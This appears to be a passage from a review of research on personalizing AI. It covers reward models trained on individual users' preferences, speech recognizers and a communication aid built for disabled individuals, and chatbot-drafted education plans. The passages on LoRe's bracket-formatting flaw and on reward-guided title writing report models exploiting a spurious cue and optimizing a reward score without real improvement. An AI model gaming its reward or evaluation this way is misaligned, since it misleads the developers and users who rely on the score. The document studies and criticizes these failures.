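The best method also depended on the amount of data. On P-SOUPS, where users disagreed about nearly every comparison, separate models were right 74% of the time with 1,000 training comparisons, and Personalized RM 55%. With 50,000 comparisons, Personalized RM reached 86% and separate models 80%. Using other users' data evidently hurts accuracy when there is little data and those users want opposite things. An atypical user of a real chatbot will nearly always be at the low end of this range of training data. The pooled model with a user label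 never got above 51% on this dataset.

One simulated user provides very little evidence about minorities, and newer base models would probably raise all the scores. Still, the experiment shows that a method can personalize successfully on average while doing little for the person who most needs it.

### Thirty comparisons from a new user

A real service also has to handle new users. Dong and colleagues gave several methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new simulated users in Personal-LLM. The pooled model, which used none of this data, was right 74% of the time. Training it a little further on the new user's choices lowered its accuracy to 71–73%. Assigning the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%.

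GPO did far better, reaching 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, which matched separate models trained on the full data. Its extra network was trained on existing users to predict some of their choices from a few others, so it could do the same for a new user without further training.

Thirty comparisons is a realistic number to ask of someone who expects to use a product for years. But the pooled model already predicted about three quarters of these new users' choices, so they were not very unusual. The experiment doesn't test a newcomer like the minority user, whose choices the pooled model predicted only 35% of the time.

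### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax." They tested a reward model's preference for safe and well-reasoned answers before and after training it further on users' choices. Before this training, it scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

| Further training on | Safety, pooled model | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled model | Reasoning, separate models |
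|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

The separate models declined on the two simulated datasets, but the pooled model declined more in every case, so "personalization tax" is a misleading name for the loss. The more likely cause is the further training itself, which can overwrite what a model learned before, especially when the new data contain contradictory choices.

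The loss still matters because a company that trained a million personal reward models would need to check that none had stopped preferring safe answers, and it couldn't test them all by hand. The scores measure only which of two existing answers a reward model prefers, so they don't show how often a chatbot trained with that model would say something dangerous.

### Data with little to personalize

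Personalization can help only where people's preferences differ and each person's choices are consistent. In the Reddit dataset, majority votes matched each of the five annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think that people's consistency with their own earlier choices probably doesn't exceed 90%, which would leave personalization at most 3 to 9 points to gain over the majority vote. Personalized RM predicted 68% of the choices correctly, against 64% for the pooled model and 65% for the pretrained one. All three are far below 81%, so most of the errors came from failing to predict what the majority preferred.

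Personalization did better with a different selection of annotators from the same dataset. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), LoRe predicted 83% of the choices of 31 new annotators, compared with 74% for a pooled model. On the PRISM ratings, no personalized method did better than the pooled model, which was right 64.5% of the time on the full test set. The best personalized method, PReF, was right 62.7% of the time.

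Eldagla and colleagues searched harder for individual preferences in real data and didn't find them. Their model splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to the user. They fitted it to PRISM and to the Community Alignment dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, then deleted the user-specific parts and measured the change in accuracy. On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same for people who had made 250 or more comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to between 5 and 50 comparisons never did better than using the shared part alone.

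They also found that an error had inflated some of LoRe's published results. The released code formatted every preferred answer as ordinary text and every rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could get nearly every comparison right by checking for the brackets. After the researchers fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model LoRe had started from. LoRe's developers agreed that the error explained the difference.

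To check whether their method was too insensitive to detect differences between users, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in PRISM, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would probably have found two groups this strongly opposed if they had existed among the real users in PRISM.

It could easily have missed a few atypical people, though. If 1% of users had an unusual need and personal weights made predictions for them 30 points more accurate, average accuracy would rise by 0.3 points, not much more than the 0.19-point variation between runs. In the main Community Alignment sample of 200 users, 1% would be two people. The method also scores answers using a fixed numerical summary produced by a general reward model. If that summary leaves out what makes a text readable for someone with dyslexia,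 personal weights cannot recover it.

These null results are good evidence that most people who rate chatbot answers don't differ in ways that are easy to learn from their ratings. They are weak evidence about disabled users, because neither dataset was designed to include many of them.

### From predicted choices to actual answers

Even when a reward model can predict a user's choices, the language model still has to write responses that the user would prefer. Training a separate language model for every user would be expensive, so researchers usually keep one language model and steer it with each user's reward model. In reward-guided decoding, the language model proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the system adds a multiple of the reward model's score to the token's log-probability, then picks the token with the highest total.

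Rezk and colleagues tested whether methods that predict users' choices well also steer a language model well. They ranked the methods by reward model accuracy, then by how often the combined system scored the user's preferred answer above the rejected one, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On the Reddit data, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. This means the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of methods in the same order about 54% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

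That test still used existing answers. For generated text, the researchers had systems write titles for scientific abstracts and measured how many words they shared with the titles the authors had really used. The link with reward accuracy disappeared, with a tau of −0.11 to −0.15. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title (out of 100) |
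|---|---|---|
| No personalization or reward model | n/a | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 66% | 46.0 |
| Random examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | n/a | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | n/a | 48.9 |

A 19-point gap in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. Yet the pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Steering had made the language model good at writing titles that the reward model scored highly, and a company that relied on this score would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

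Putting examples in the prompt worked best for language models with at least 3 billion parameters, but not for the smallest model. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the retrieval method also put examples in the prompt, but it did only about as well as guessing. The two results are compatible because that comparison used Llama-2-7B, an older model not trained to follow instructions, to judge between two answers, whereas the newer models had to imitate a style. The newer result is the better guide for current chatbots. It is also useful to users, because they can paste in examples of answers that worked for them without waiting for anyone to build a reward model.

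However, word overlap is a poor measure of whether a text meets a user's needs. A good title can share few words with the original, and an explanation can be too long to get through even if it shares many words with a readable one. Apparently, no one has run this test with comprehension as the outcome.

Another way to use a reward model is to have it choose one of many answers written by the language model. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tried this on product reviews and found that personal reward models, each trained on one user, chose worse answers than a pooled model. The personal models' scores correlated slightly better with answer quality on average (0.43 compared with 0.40), but for 25% of users the personal model gave almost the same score to every answer, so its choice was close to random. The pooled model never failed in this way.

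There were only 20 users, so a quarter of them is five people, but these users had the longest histories, and newer users would have even less data to learn from. Zhang and He propose a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty for each answer. During training, examples the model can't predict count for less, so they no longer push it toward giving every answer the same score. When choosing among 30 candidate answers, this method achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, depending on the task.

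*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions by different users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them, and the reward models had to pick the first. The highest score in any subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself.

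In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so they could only guess what people in general would want. Ma and colleagues take the best models' low accuracy as a sign that they struggle with personalization, but it mostly shows that a general idea of quality isn't enough. When the researchers added the user's past questions directly to the input, accuracy fell. When they first had another model turn those questions into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. A user could also check such a list and cross out mistakes.

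Reward models built for personalization did worse, at roughly 49% to 68%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods designed to learn from a person's earlier choices, which the researchers had to adapt because each user in the test had only one question. Test scores were also only modestly correlated with the quality of the resulting answers. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model selected among answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. Both correlations are higher than for two earlier tests, but six models are too few to support firm conclusions.

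### Does helping the minority cost anyone else?

Gârbacea argues that personalization is a "genuine Pareto improvement," meaning that users with minority preferences get a better model and nobody else gets a worse one. If this is right, personalization avoids the conflict in MaxMin-RLHF, where protecting the worst-off group can mean worse answers for the others.

Personalization could in principle help minority users without hurting others, because a service that gives each person a different answer doesn't have to favor one person over another. The methods tested so far don't reliably achieve this. In the Personal-LLM results, GPO raised accuracy for the minority user from 35% to 81%, but lowered it for another user from 82% to 46%. Separate models helped the minority user almost as much, but lowered accuracy for two others by 2 and 5 points. Personalized RM was the only method that helped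 the minority user without leaving anyone else worse off than under the pooled model, but it helped that user the least of the three.

A developer could get closer to a Pareto improvement by keeping the pooled model as a fallback. The system would set aside some of each user's choices and use the personalized model only if it predicted them better than the pooled model did. About thirty choices would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 82% to 46%, but detecting a 5-point loss would take several hundred. Many users would stay with the pooled model, which is probably right for them.

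Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on a standard benchmark. Because those are averages, they could come entirely from users who were already well served.

She proposes bounded personalization, which sorts a model's behavior into three categories. Style, length, format and level of expertise are clearly appropriate to personalize, because they mainly affect the user. Personalization needs safeguards when it involves sensitive topics or vulnerable people, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information must be the same for everyone.

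This is a reasonable way to stop a personal reward model from learning to reward falsehoods that its user enjoys. Disability complicates the boundaries, though, because whether advice is safe can depend on who receives it, as with the blind user whom a chatbot told to touch a hot pan. Everyone should get the same standard of safety, but meeting it requires different instructions for different users. Personalizing format and length can also do harm, since the student with dyslexia might choose the dense version and learn less from it. Gârbacea lists accommodating "diverse learning styles" among the benefits for education, although Pashler and colleagues found no adequate evidence for that practice.

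Personalization creates two further risks for disabled users in particular. One is to privacy, since a system can infer from someone's choices a health condition they have deliberately not mentioned. An insurer or employer might treat a record of always choosing short sentences and audio as a diagnosis, though it isn't one. Gârbacea suggests collecting as little data as possible and giving users the right to delete it.

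The other risk is that the system fits a person's current preferences so well that those preferences stop changing. A student who needs short sentences at fourteen may be ready for harder texts at fifteen, but a reward model trained on last year's choices will keep favoring the easy ones. Schools must review a student's individualized education program (IEP) at least once a year for this reason, but a personal reward model gets no regular review unless its developers schedule one.

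## Models trained on one disabled person's data

Personalized reward models have to infer what someone wants from a small number of choices. Two disabled researchers instead trained models on their own speech or writing. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct outputs rather than on preference comparisons. For a speech recognizer, those outputs are transcripts of what the person said, and for a communication aid, they are the endings of sentences the person wrote.

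### A recognizer built by its user

Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal, has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, a disorder in which nervous system damage makes it hard to control the muscles used in speech. Strangers struggle to understand him. He can type and have a computer read the text aloud, but he types slowly, and few people wait for him to finish. His family and his longtime collaborator Fernando Lobo have no trouble understanding his speech, so a machine might be able to learn its patterns too.

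*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Condado adapted Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model. In August and September 2026, he wrote 765 sentences and read them aloud in his office, using an ordinary webcam microphone. The recordings lasted 3 hours and 22 minutes, and nobody had to transcribe them because he had written the sentences himself. Lobo wrote another 100 sentences for the test without seeing the first set, and Condado recorded those on a different day.

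| Whisper model | Word errors before | Word errors after | Character errors before | Character errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 49.2% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 7.3% |
| Large-v3 | 30.4% | 12.4% | 15.6% | 5.4% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. With the larger model, the rate fell from nearly one error for every three words spoken to one for every eight. Many of the remaining errors are a single wrong sound, and a listener can often work out the intended word from context.

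Condado then wrote a phone app, AVoz, with one large button. It sends his speech over an encrypted connection to his own computer, which returns a transcript for the phone to read aloud. On a local network, this takes an average of 1.85 seconds. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to people who can't follow his speech. He also hears the synthetic voice, so he knows when to repeat himself.

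Using new sentences made the test much more demanding. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) found that their recognizer got 2.6% of characters wrong on sentences that had appeared in its training data and 6.4% wrong on new ones. But Condado was still reading aloud in a quiet room. He and Lobo report that accuracy is noticeably worse in noisy places, and they haven't yet measured it in conversation.

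### Low-rank adaptation

Condado's method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights alone. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, or matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses their product as a correction:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

(This leaves out a constant that scales the correction.) If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. Condado chose a rank of 8, so $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they contain only 16,000 numbers. He corrected only some of the matrices, which left about 4 million numbers to train in a model with 1.55 billion. The training therefore fit on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with 64 gigabytes of memory.

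LoRA trains a small correction to a model, which can't express every change that retraining the whole model could. Muller, Tóth and Roberts (2026), in *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR*, measured the difference for a Hungarian man with severe dysarthria after a stroke, using 33 minutes of his speech. LoRA reduced character errors from 29.5% to 13.9%, and retraining every weight reduced them to 11.4%. Both took under eight minutes. LoRA's main advantage was storage, which matters mainly to a service with thousands of users. Its file was 63 megabytes, while a full copy of the model was 3.1 gigabytes.

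### Speakers who needed more data

Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with a German speaker who read aloud for 92 hours, mostly fairy tales. Recording took so much effort that the speaker did it at home, with long breaks. Training on only 1.4 hours of data cut the word error rate on read sentences from 128% to 15.8%, but the rate was still 38.0% on speech from everyday use of the resulting app. Training on all the reading lowered the everyday rate to 7.8%. Condado's 12.4% also comes from read sentences, so his everyday error rate may well be higher.

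The speaker could correct the app's transcripts, and these corrections added 8.8 hours of training data. Condado and Lobo plan to collect training data this way too, so that ordinary use would gradually replace recording sessions.

A Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe was a much harder case. Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) recorded 137 sessions with the teenager for *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*. The teenager said of reading sentences aloud, "I constantly feel such powerlessness and a sense of futility." The researchers switched to scripted dialogues about the teenager's interests, with a synthetic voice playing the other character.

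| Speaker | Speech used | What the error rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condado, Portuguese | 3.4 hours | Words | 30% | 12% |
| German speaker (Huber and colleagues) | 99 hours | Words | 128% | 10% |
| Hungarian speaker (Muller and colleagues) | 33 minutes | Characters | 29% | 14% |
| Czech teenager (Nadrchal and colleagues) | 27 hours | Characters | 88–153% | 43–64% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but the amount of training speech alone doesn't determine the results. The teenager finds the Czech system useful, although it gets about half of all characters wrong. On short isolated recordings, it got 57% of characters wrong, compared with an average of 71% for the teenager's assistants. In person, though, the assistants can also read lips and ask the teenager to repeat things.

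### Personal recognizers for hundreds of people

Results from single cases could be luck, but much larger studies had already found that personal recognizers work. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) covers 432 people with disordered speech, who each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6% for personal models and 31% for models that weren't adapted to the speaker. The improvements were largest for the most severely affected speakers.

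Large improvements don't always make a recognizer good enough to use. Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, set a target word error rate of 15% or less for home commands such as "Turn on the radio." At that level, Google's voice assistant carried out about 80% of commands correctly. The table shows the share of speakers whose models reached the target.

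| Severity of speech impairment | No personal data | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) | All recordings (typically 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Four minutes of speech is enough for most people with a mild impairment to reach the target, but nearly a third of those with a severe impairment miss it even with everything they recorded. The true results are probably worse, because the study included only people who had recorded more than 1,000 phrases. Recording 1,500 phrases takes four to seven hours, so the study left out people who couldn't manage hours of recording.

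Shared models have since provided part of the benefit of personal ones. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, trained a large Google recognizer on about 1,000 hours of disordered speech alongside roughly 100,000 hours of other speech. Adding the disordered speech cut the word error rate on such speech from 28.8% to 17.5%, with no significant loss of accuracy for typical speakers. Personal models had an error rate of 11.3% on the same test, so the shared model closed 64% of the gap. The personal models were much smaller, and a large model adapted to each person might do better still.

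The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings for researchers to share, has brought further progress. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best team achieved a word error rate of 8.1% with a shared model. By November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues could train on about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people. But for the speakers whose speech an ordinary recognizer transcribed least accurately, their model still got 30.6% of characters wrong on new sentences, down from 51.9%.

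About 1% of the training data was enough to help this minority because users of a shared speech recognizer don't need conflicting outputs. When people with and without dysarthria say "Turn on the radio," the same transcript is right for both, and the recording contains the differences in how they speak. The problem was that people with speech disabilities were missing from the data. Adding data from a minority can't repair a reward model that has to give an answer one score for users who want opposite things.

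### A communication aid trained on its author's messages

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, has had a speech impairment since he was a teenager. He talks to people by typing on his phone in large letters and showing them the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to finish his sentences the way he would.

For seven months, he typed his side of every face-to-face conversation into an app that saved it, which produced 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words. He removed messages he didn't want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed 269 that it classed as offensive. The researchers then split each message after every word and trained the model to continue from each split. For example, the model learned to continue "hello," with "how are you?" and "hello, how" with "are you?"

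Weinberg voted on which of several models wrote sentences that sounded most like his. His votes were used to choose the model, not to train it. The winner was GPT-4.1-mini, a general OpenAI model that had presumably already been preference-trained. Fine-tuning it on his messages cost about $120.

Weinberg used the result for three months in 2025. Suggestions appeared in gray after his cursor as he typed, and he could tap to accept all of the text or only the first few words. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without them. However, he accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, for about 7.5 words each time. That is about 1,150 words, or roughly 2% of what he wrote if his messages stayed the same length, so his conversations can't have become much faster overall. Weinberg and colleagues themselves call the gains marginal.

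The model was better at sounding like him. It switched between Spanish and English mid-sentence, as he does, and used Argentine slang. When he began to explain what a knish is, it finished the sentence in his casual tone. It was most useful when he described his research, which he had done many times before. In one meeting it contributed 74 words. It was nearly useless when he helped a friend fix code, and at an airport he rejected all 130 of its suggestions.

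### Unwanted words

Some suggestions revealed things Weinberg hadn't chosen to share. They mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself at an academic event, and again in small talk about the weekend. Others included details of his family history that appeared only once or twice in the training data. He could reject these suggestions, but people often read his screen as he types, so they could see them first. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

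Hidden context can also be a problem within one person's data. Weinberg says different things to different listeners, but the model received only the words he had typed so far in the current message. It could learn that he sometimes mentions his religion, but not to whom. The researchers left out the earlier conversation because they couldn't reliably tell where one conversation ended and another began. Including it would probably help, but the app would also need to record what other people said to him.

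The model also influenced what he said in less obvious ways. In a sentence about a study, he once accepted a suggested ending that was accurate but that he hadn't intended to say. Over time, he noticed that the suggestions led him toward familiar topics and vocabulary.

His messages weren't an accurate record of how he talks, either. Within two weeks of starting to save them, he was swearing less and avoiding dark jokes, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbor. The filter then removed some of the remaining rough language. He was comfortable with that because he didn't trust a model to know when to swear, but the result was more polite than he is.

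### Why one person's data was enough

Both projects had known correct outputs to train on. Condado knew which words he had read aloud, and Weinberg's messages showed how each of his sentences ended. A preference comparison, by contrast, shows only which of two answers someone liked better.

Each person could also supply far more information than a user who rates a few answers. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so thirty comparisons provide at most thirty bits. Weinberg's messages contained about 168,000 words, and nearly every word was an example of what he would write next. He produced the messages in conversations he would have had anyway.

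The models' earlier training also helped. Whisper could already transcribe Portuguese, so it mainly had to learn how Condado pronounces it. Training on other people's data can further reduce the number of recordings needed from the target speaker. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, adapted Whisper to eight people with dysarthria. When they trained it on other dysarthric speakers first, 128 recordings from the target speaker worked about as well as 256 did without that step.

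Finally, the users could check every output. Condado knows what he meant to say, and an error delays him by a few seconds. Weinberg could reject a suggestion by continuing to type.

These conditions mostly don't hold when someone needs an explanation or advice. The student with dyslexia can't write the explanation of the moon's phases that they need, because they don't understand the phases yet. A model trained on the student's own essays would learn to write like the student, including the mistakes. The student also can't easily tell whether an explanation is wrong, or whether they will remember it the next day. A teacher could use quizzes to find which explanations the student had understood, and train a model on those. But each example would take a lesson and a quiz, so a year of schooling might produce a few hundred.

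A personal speech recognizer could still help such a student indirectly. Without one, someone who types slowly and whose speech a chatbot can't transcribe may hardly be able to ask it anything.

### Who can't build one

Condado has a doctorate and has designed assistive software for about twenty years. He and Lobo have published their code and instructions for other disabled people and their families, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown people without their expertise can repeat the process. Weinberg also programs and types on a full keyboard. He and his colleagues limit their conclusions to people without a cognitive impairment who can read, write and review suggestions.

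The need for programming skill may be the easiest barrier to lower. Muller, who works through an eye-gaze interface, used Claude Opus 5 to draft and debug the scripts for the Hungarian experiments. But a coding assistant can't do the recording, and Tobin and colleagues point out that recording is hard for people whose conditions affect literacy, dexterity, cognition or stamina. Speech can also change as a condition progresses, so a personal model may need new recordings just as they become harder to make.

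Many people would also need a collaborator. The Czech teenager relied on a university team for the recording sessions, the software and the server. Condado and Lobo suggest that if people familiar with someone's speech can understand it, a recognizer should be able to learn it. The Czech results suggest this has limits, because the teenager's assistants understand far more when they can see the speaker's lips, which a microphone can't record.

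Keeping the data private takes resources too. Condado's recordings never leave computers he controls, because he owns one powerful enough to run the model. Weinberg had to upload his messages to OpenAI, and the model's suggestions stopped working when he went camping somewhere with no signal.

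## Education programs drafted by chatbots

Condado and Weinberg each trained a model on thousands of words from one person, but a teacher who asks a chatbot to draft an individualized education program (IEP) usually gives it only a short description of the child. The draft therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned about children in general. Because the law requires an IEP to fit one child, these drafts are a direct test of whether a general-purpose model can tailor its writing to an individual.

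### Teachers who use chatbots

*Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports on a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights. In the 2024–25 school year, 57% of special education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans (which set out accommodations under the Rehabilitation Act), up from 39% the year before. The share who used it to write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%. More used it for smaller tasks, such as finding trends in a student's progress (31%) or choosing accommodations (28%).

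Only 275 special education teachers took part, so the 57% could be off by about six points in either direction. The survey also counted teachers rather than plans, so it doesn't show that chatbots write 15% of all plans.

Teachers report that AI saves them a lot of time on individualized education programs (IEPs). In Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs*, special education teacher Casey Celeste estimates that a solid IEP takes four to six hours without AI and less than half that with it. A California teacher used to spend about 45 minutes on three or four goals for each student, partly because she had to look through a thick binder of state standards (Michigan Public, 2026). One district halved its preparation time, according to Peetz Stephens's *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (2026).

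### Trials of goal writing

Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on the IEP's annual goals. Rakap and Balikci randomly assigned 30 teachers of preschoolers with autism to write goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups received written advice on "SMART" goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and the ChatGPT group also received a handout on using the chatbot. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10, and the 15 without it scored between 5.5 and 9.2, according to Government Technology's *AI for IEPs*.

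An earlier study by Rakap found that novice teachers also wrote better goals with ChatGPT, and in significantly less time. They benefited whether or not they had previous training in writing IEPs.

Experienced teachers seem to have less to gain. Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and her colleagues studied 56 special educators from 22 states, who wrote goals from a student's profile and then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. The researchers compared the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and found no significant difference. A large drop in quality would probably have been visible, though the result doesn't prove the two sets were equally good. Most of the teachers thought ChatGPT's goals were at least as good as those a special education teacher would write.

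A chatbot can therefore help an inexperienced teacher write goals that look more like an expert's. The trials don't show whether that teacher could later write good goals alone. This is a reasonable worry, because the Turkish students who practiced with GPT Base did worse on their exams. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the teacher's own editing. *Goals, Properly Technical* (Hammond, 2026), a study of special education teachers who used ChatGPT to write goals, lists the lack of data on their revisions as a limitation.

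### A good goal that fits almost anyone

It helps for a goal to be clear and measurable, but such a goal may still not fit the child. For example, "By May, the student will read a passage and answer questions about it with 80% accuracy in four out of five attempts" is specific and measurable and has a deadline, but a school could give the same goal to thousands of students.

A target score on reading comprehension questions would be a poor goal for a fourteen-year-old with dyslexia who reads slowly but understands well when listening. A low score could come from slow reading, so the teacher wouldn't know whether comprehension needed work. A goal of going from 70 to 100 words a minute is better because it is based on this student's specific difficulty and current reading speed.

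The trials contain some evidence that chatbots help teachers tailor goals to each child as well as improve how the goals are written. Rakap found that goals written with ChatGPT addressed the children's particular strengths and needs more fully than the other group's. In the preschool trial, teachers with ChatGPT devoted a larger share of their goals to communication, social skills, movement, sensory needs and self-care, while teachers without it focused more on behavior and early academic skills.

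A literature review in the National Association of Special Education Teachers' *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT may prompt teachers to consider areas they would otherwise overlook. But communication, social skills and sensory needs are also areas a model would associate with autism in general. The chatbot may have reminded teachers of real needs, or it may have added the usual autism goals to every plan. Researchers could test this by describing to the chatbot an autistic child who communicates well but can't yet hold a pencil, and checking whether its plan still includes communication goals.

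### What changes between drafts

An individualized draft should change when a relevant fact about the child changes, and otherwise keep much the same substance. For Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025), Georgetown University students tested this on public demonstrations of two products, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. They entered short descriptions of imaginary students and compared the plans.

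Some of the changes had no good reason. The testers gave MagicSchool otherwise identical descriptions of two autistic students, one male and one female. The boy's plan listed technology and science as strengths and the girl's did not, although neither description mentioned any interests. Repeating the same description also produced different plans. For a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one Playground draft offered a quiet space for prayer, while another had the child attend a monthly cultural and religious discussion group.

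Other parts of the plans hardly changed when they should have. The vast majority of plans from both products defined success as performing a skill correctly 80% of the time. That may be a sensible target for spelling, but for crossing a road it allows one failure in five attempts. It also doesn't account for where the child starts. A student who already succeeds 78% of the time would need almost no progress, while one who succeeds 10% of the time might need several years. Since *Endrew F.*, a goal has to be ambitious for the particular child, so a standard percentage is a warning sign that the goal wasn't set with that child in mind.

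MagicSchool also assumed that autistic students had problems with social communication, sensory input and transitions, even though the testers hadn't described any. A busy teacher might leave such an assumption in the plan because it sounds plausible.

The tests were short and used demonstration versions, and the lab's summary gives few counts, so the tests don't show how often the products make such errors now. Variation between drafts isn't always a fault, because two good teachers could write different plans that both suit the same child. Still, the tests examine individualization more directly than the trials of goal writing do.

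Preference training may contribute to the sameness. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) cites earlier research in which models tended to produce typical, uniform text after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. But training can't be the main cause of the 80% target, because human teachers overuse it too, as Foo Law Lab acknowledges.

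Plans written without AI are often generic. According to Educating All Learners Alliance's *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI*, most districts use software that makes staff choose from standard options. Olivia Coleman, a researcher at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 IEPs from before chatbots were widely available. She told Blad that she can often tell when the same teacher wrote several plans because the wording and objectives repeat. One mother told Government Technology that her son's IEP repeatedly contained another boy's name because a teacher with more than 35 plans to write had copied and pasted. A chatbot's draft should be compared with plans like these as well as with an ideal plan.

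### Testing for fit

One way to test whether a model uses what it knows about a student is to remove a fact and see whether the answer changes. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Borchers and Shou did this with 75 math tutoring situations. They made five extra versions of each, leaving out one element at a time, such as the student's wrong steps or the hints already given. Three models answered every version, giving 1,350 replies. The replies changed detectably only when the student's wrong steps were missing.

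The models, two versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may use more of the information. But the method would work well for IEPs. A researcher could change a student's reading speed or remove a hearing loss from the description, then check whether the goals and services changed to match.

Another test would be to give a teacher ten anonymous drafts and ask which of ten students each one describes. Someone guessing at random would match one correctly on average. If a teacher who knew the students did little better, the drafts would not be individualized, however well they scored for clarity. None of the goal-writing trials described above included such a test.

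### A system that keeps the parents' words

Chen and Ou built a system in Taiwan that starts from an interview with a preschooler's parents or other caregivers instead of a teacher's summary. The model has to fill in a fixed form, which makes it easier to trace a goal back to something a person said:

1. It records each concern with a direct quotation from the interview, assigns it to one of six areas of development, and marks exactly one concern as the main one.
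2. It writes an annual goal as something the child will do, with a measure of success such as a count, a number of minutes or a percentage.
3. It divides the annual goal into two or three steps for the school's semesters.

Suppose a grandmother says that a boy screams whenever it is time to leave the playground. The system might record her sentence as a social and emotional concern and set an annual goal of leaving calmly on four out of five visits, with two out of five as the first step. A teacher who doubts the goal can look up the grandmother's sentence and ask her about it.

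The quotation shows where the concern came from, but not whether the goal is right. The boy might scream because he is tired, because he doesn't understand that he will come back, or because leaving means a noisy bus ride. A school would have to find out which, and the law requires a proper evaluation as well as the family's account.

The system also hasn't been tested on real families. GPT-5.4 wrote 80 imaginary interviews, two experts scored them, and the researchers kept the best 25. They used 15 of these, along with 567 other synthetic examples, to train a small open model that a school can run on its own computer. On the remaining 10 interviews, the small model's output was closer to the experts' answers than GPT-5.4's was, with text similarity scores of 0.779 and 0.726. Learning the experts' style would by itself raise this score, so it is weak evidence that the small model's goals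 fit the children better. Two of the larger commercial models did slightly better than the small one on the quotations.

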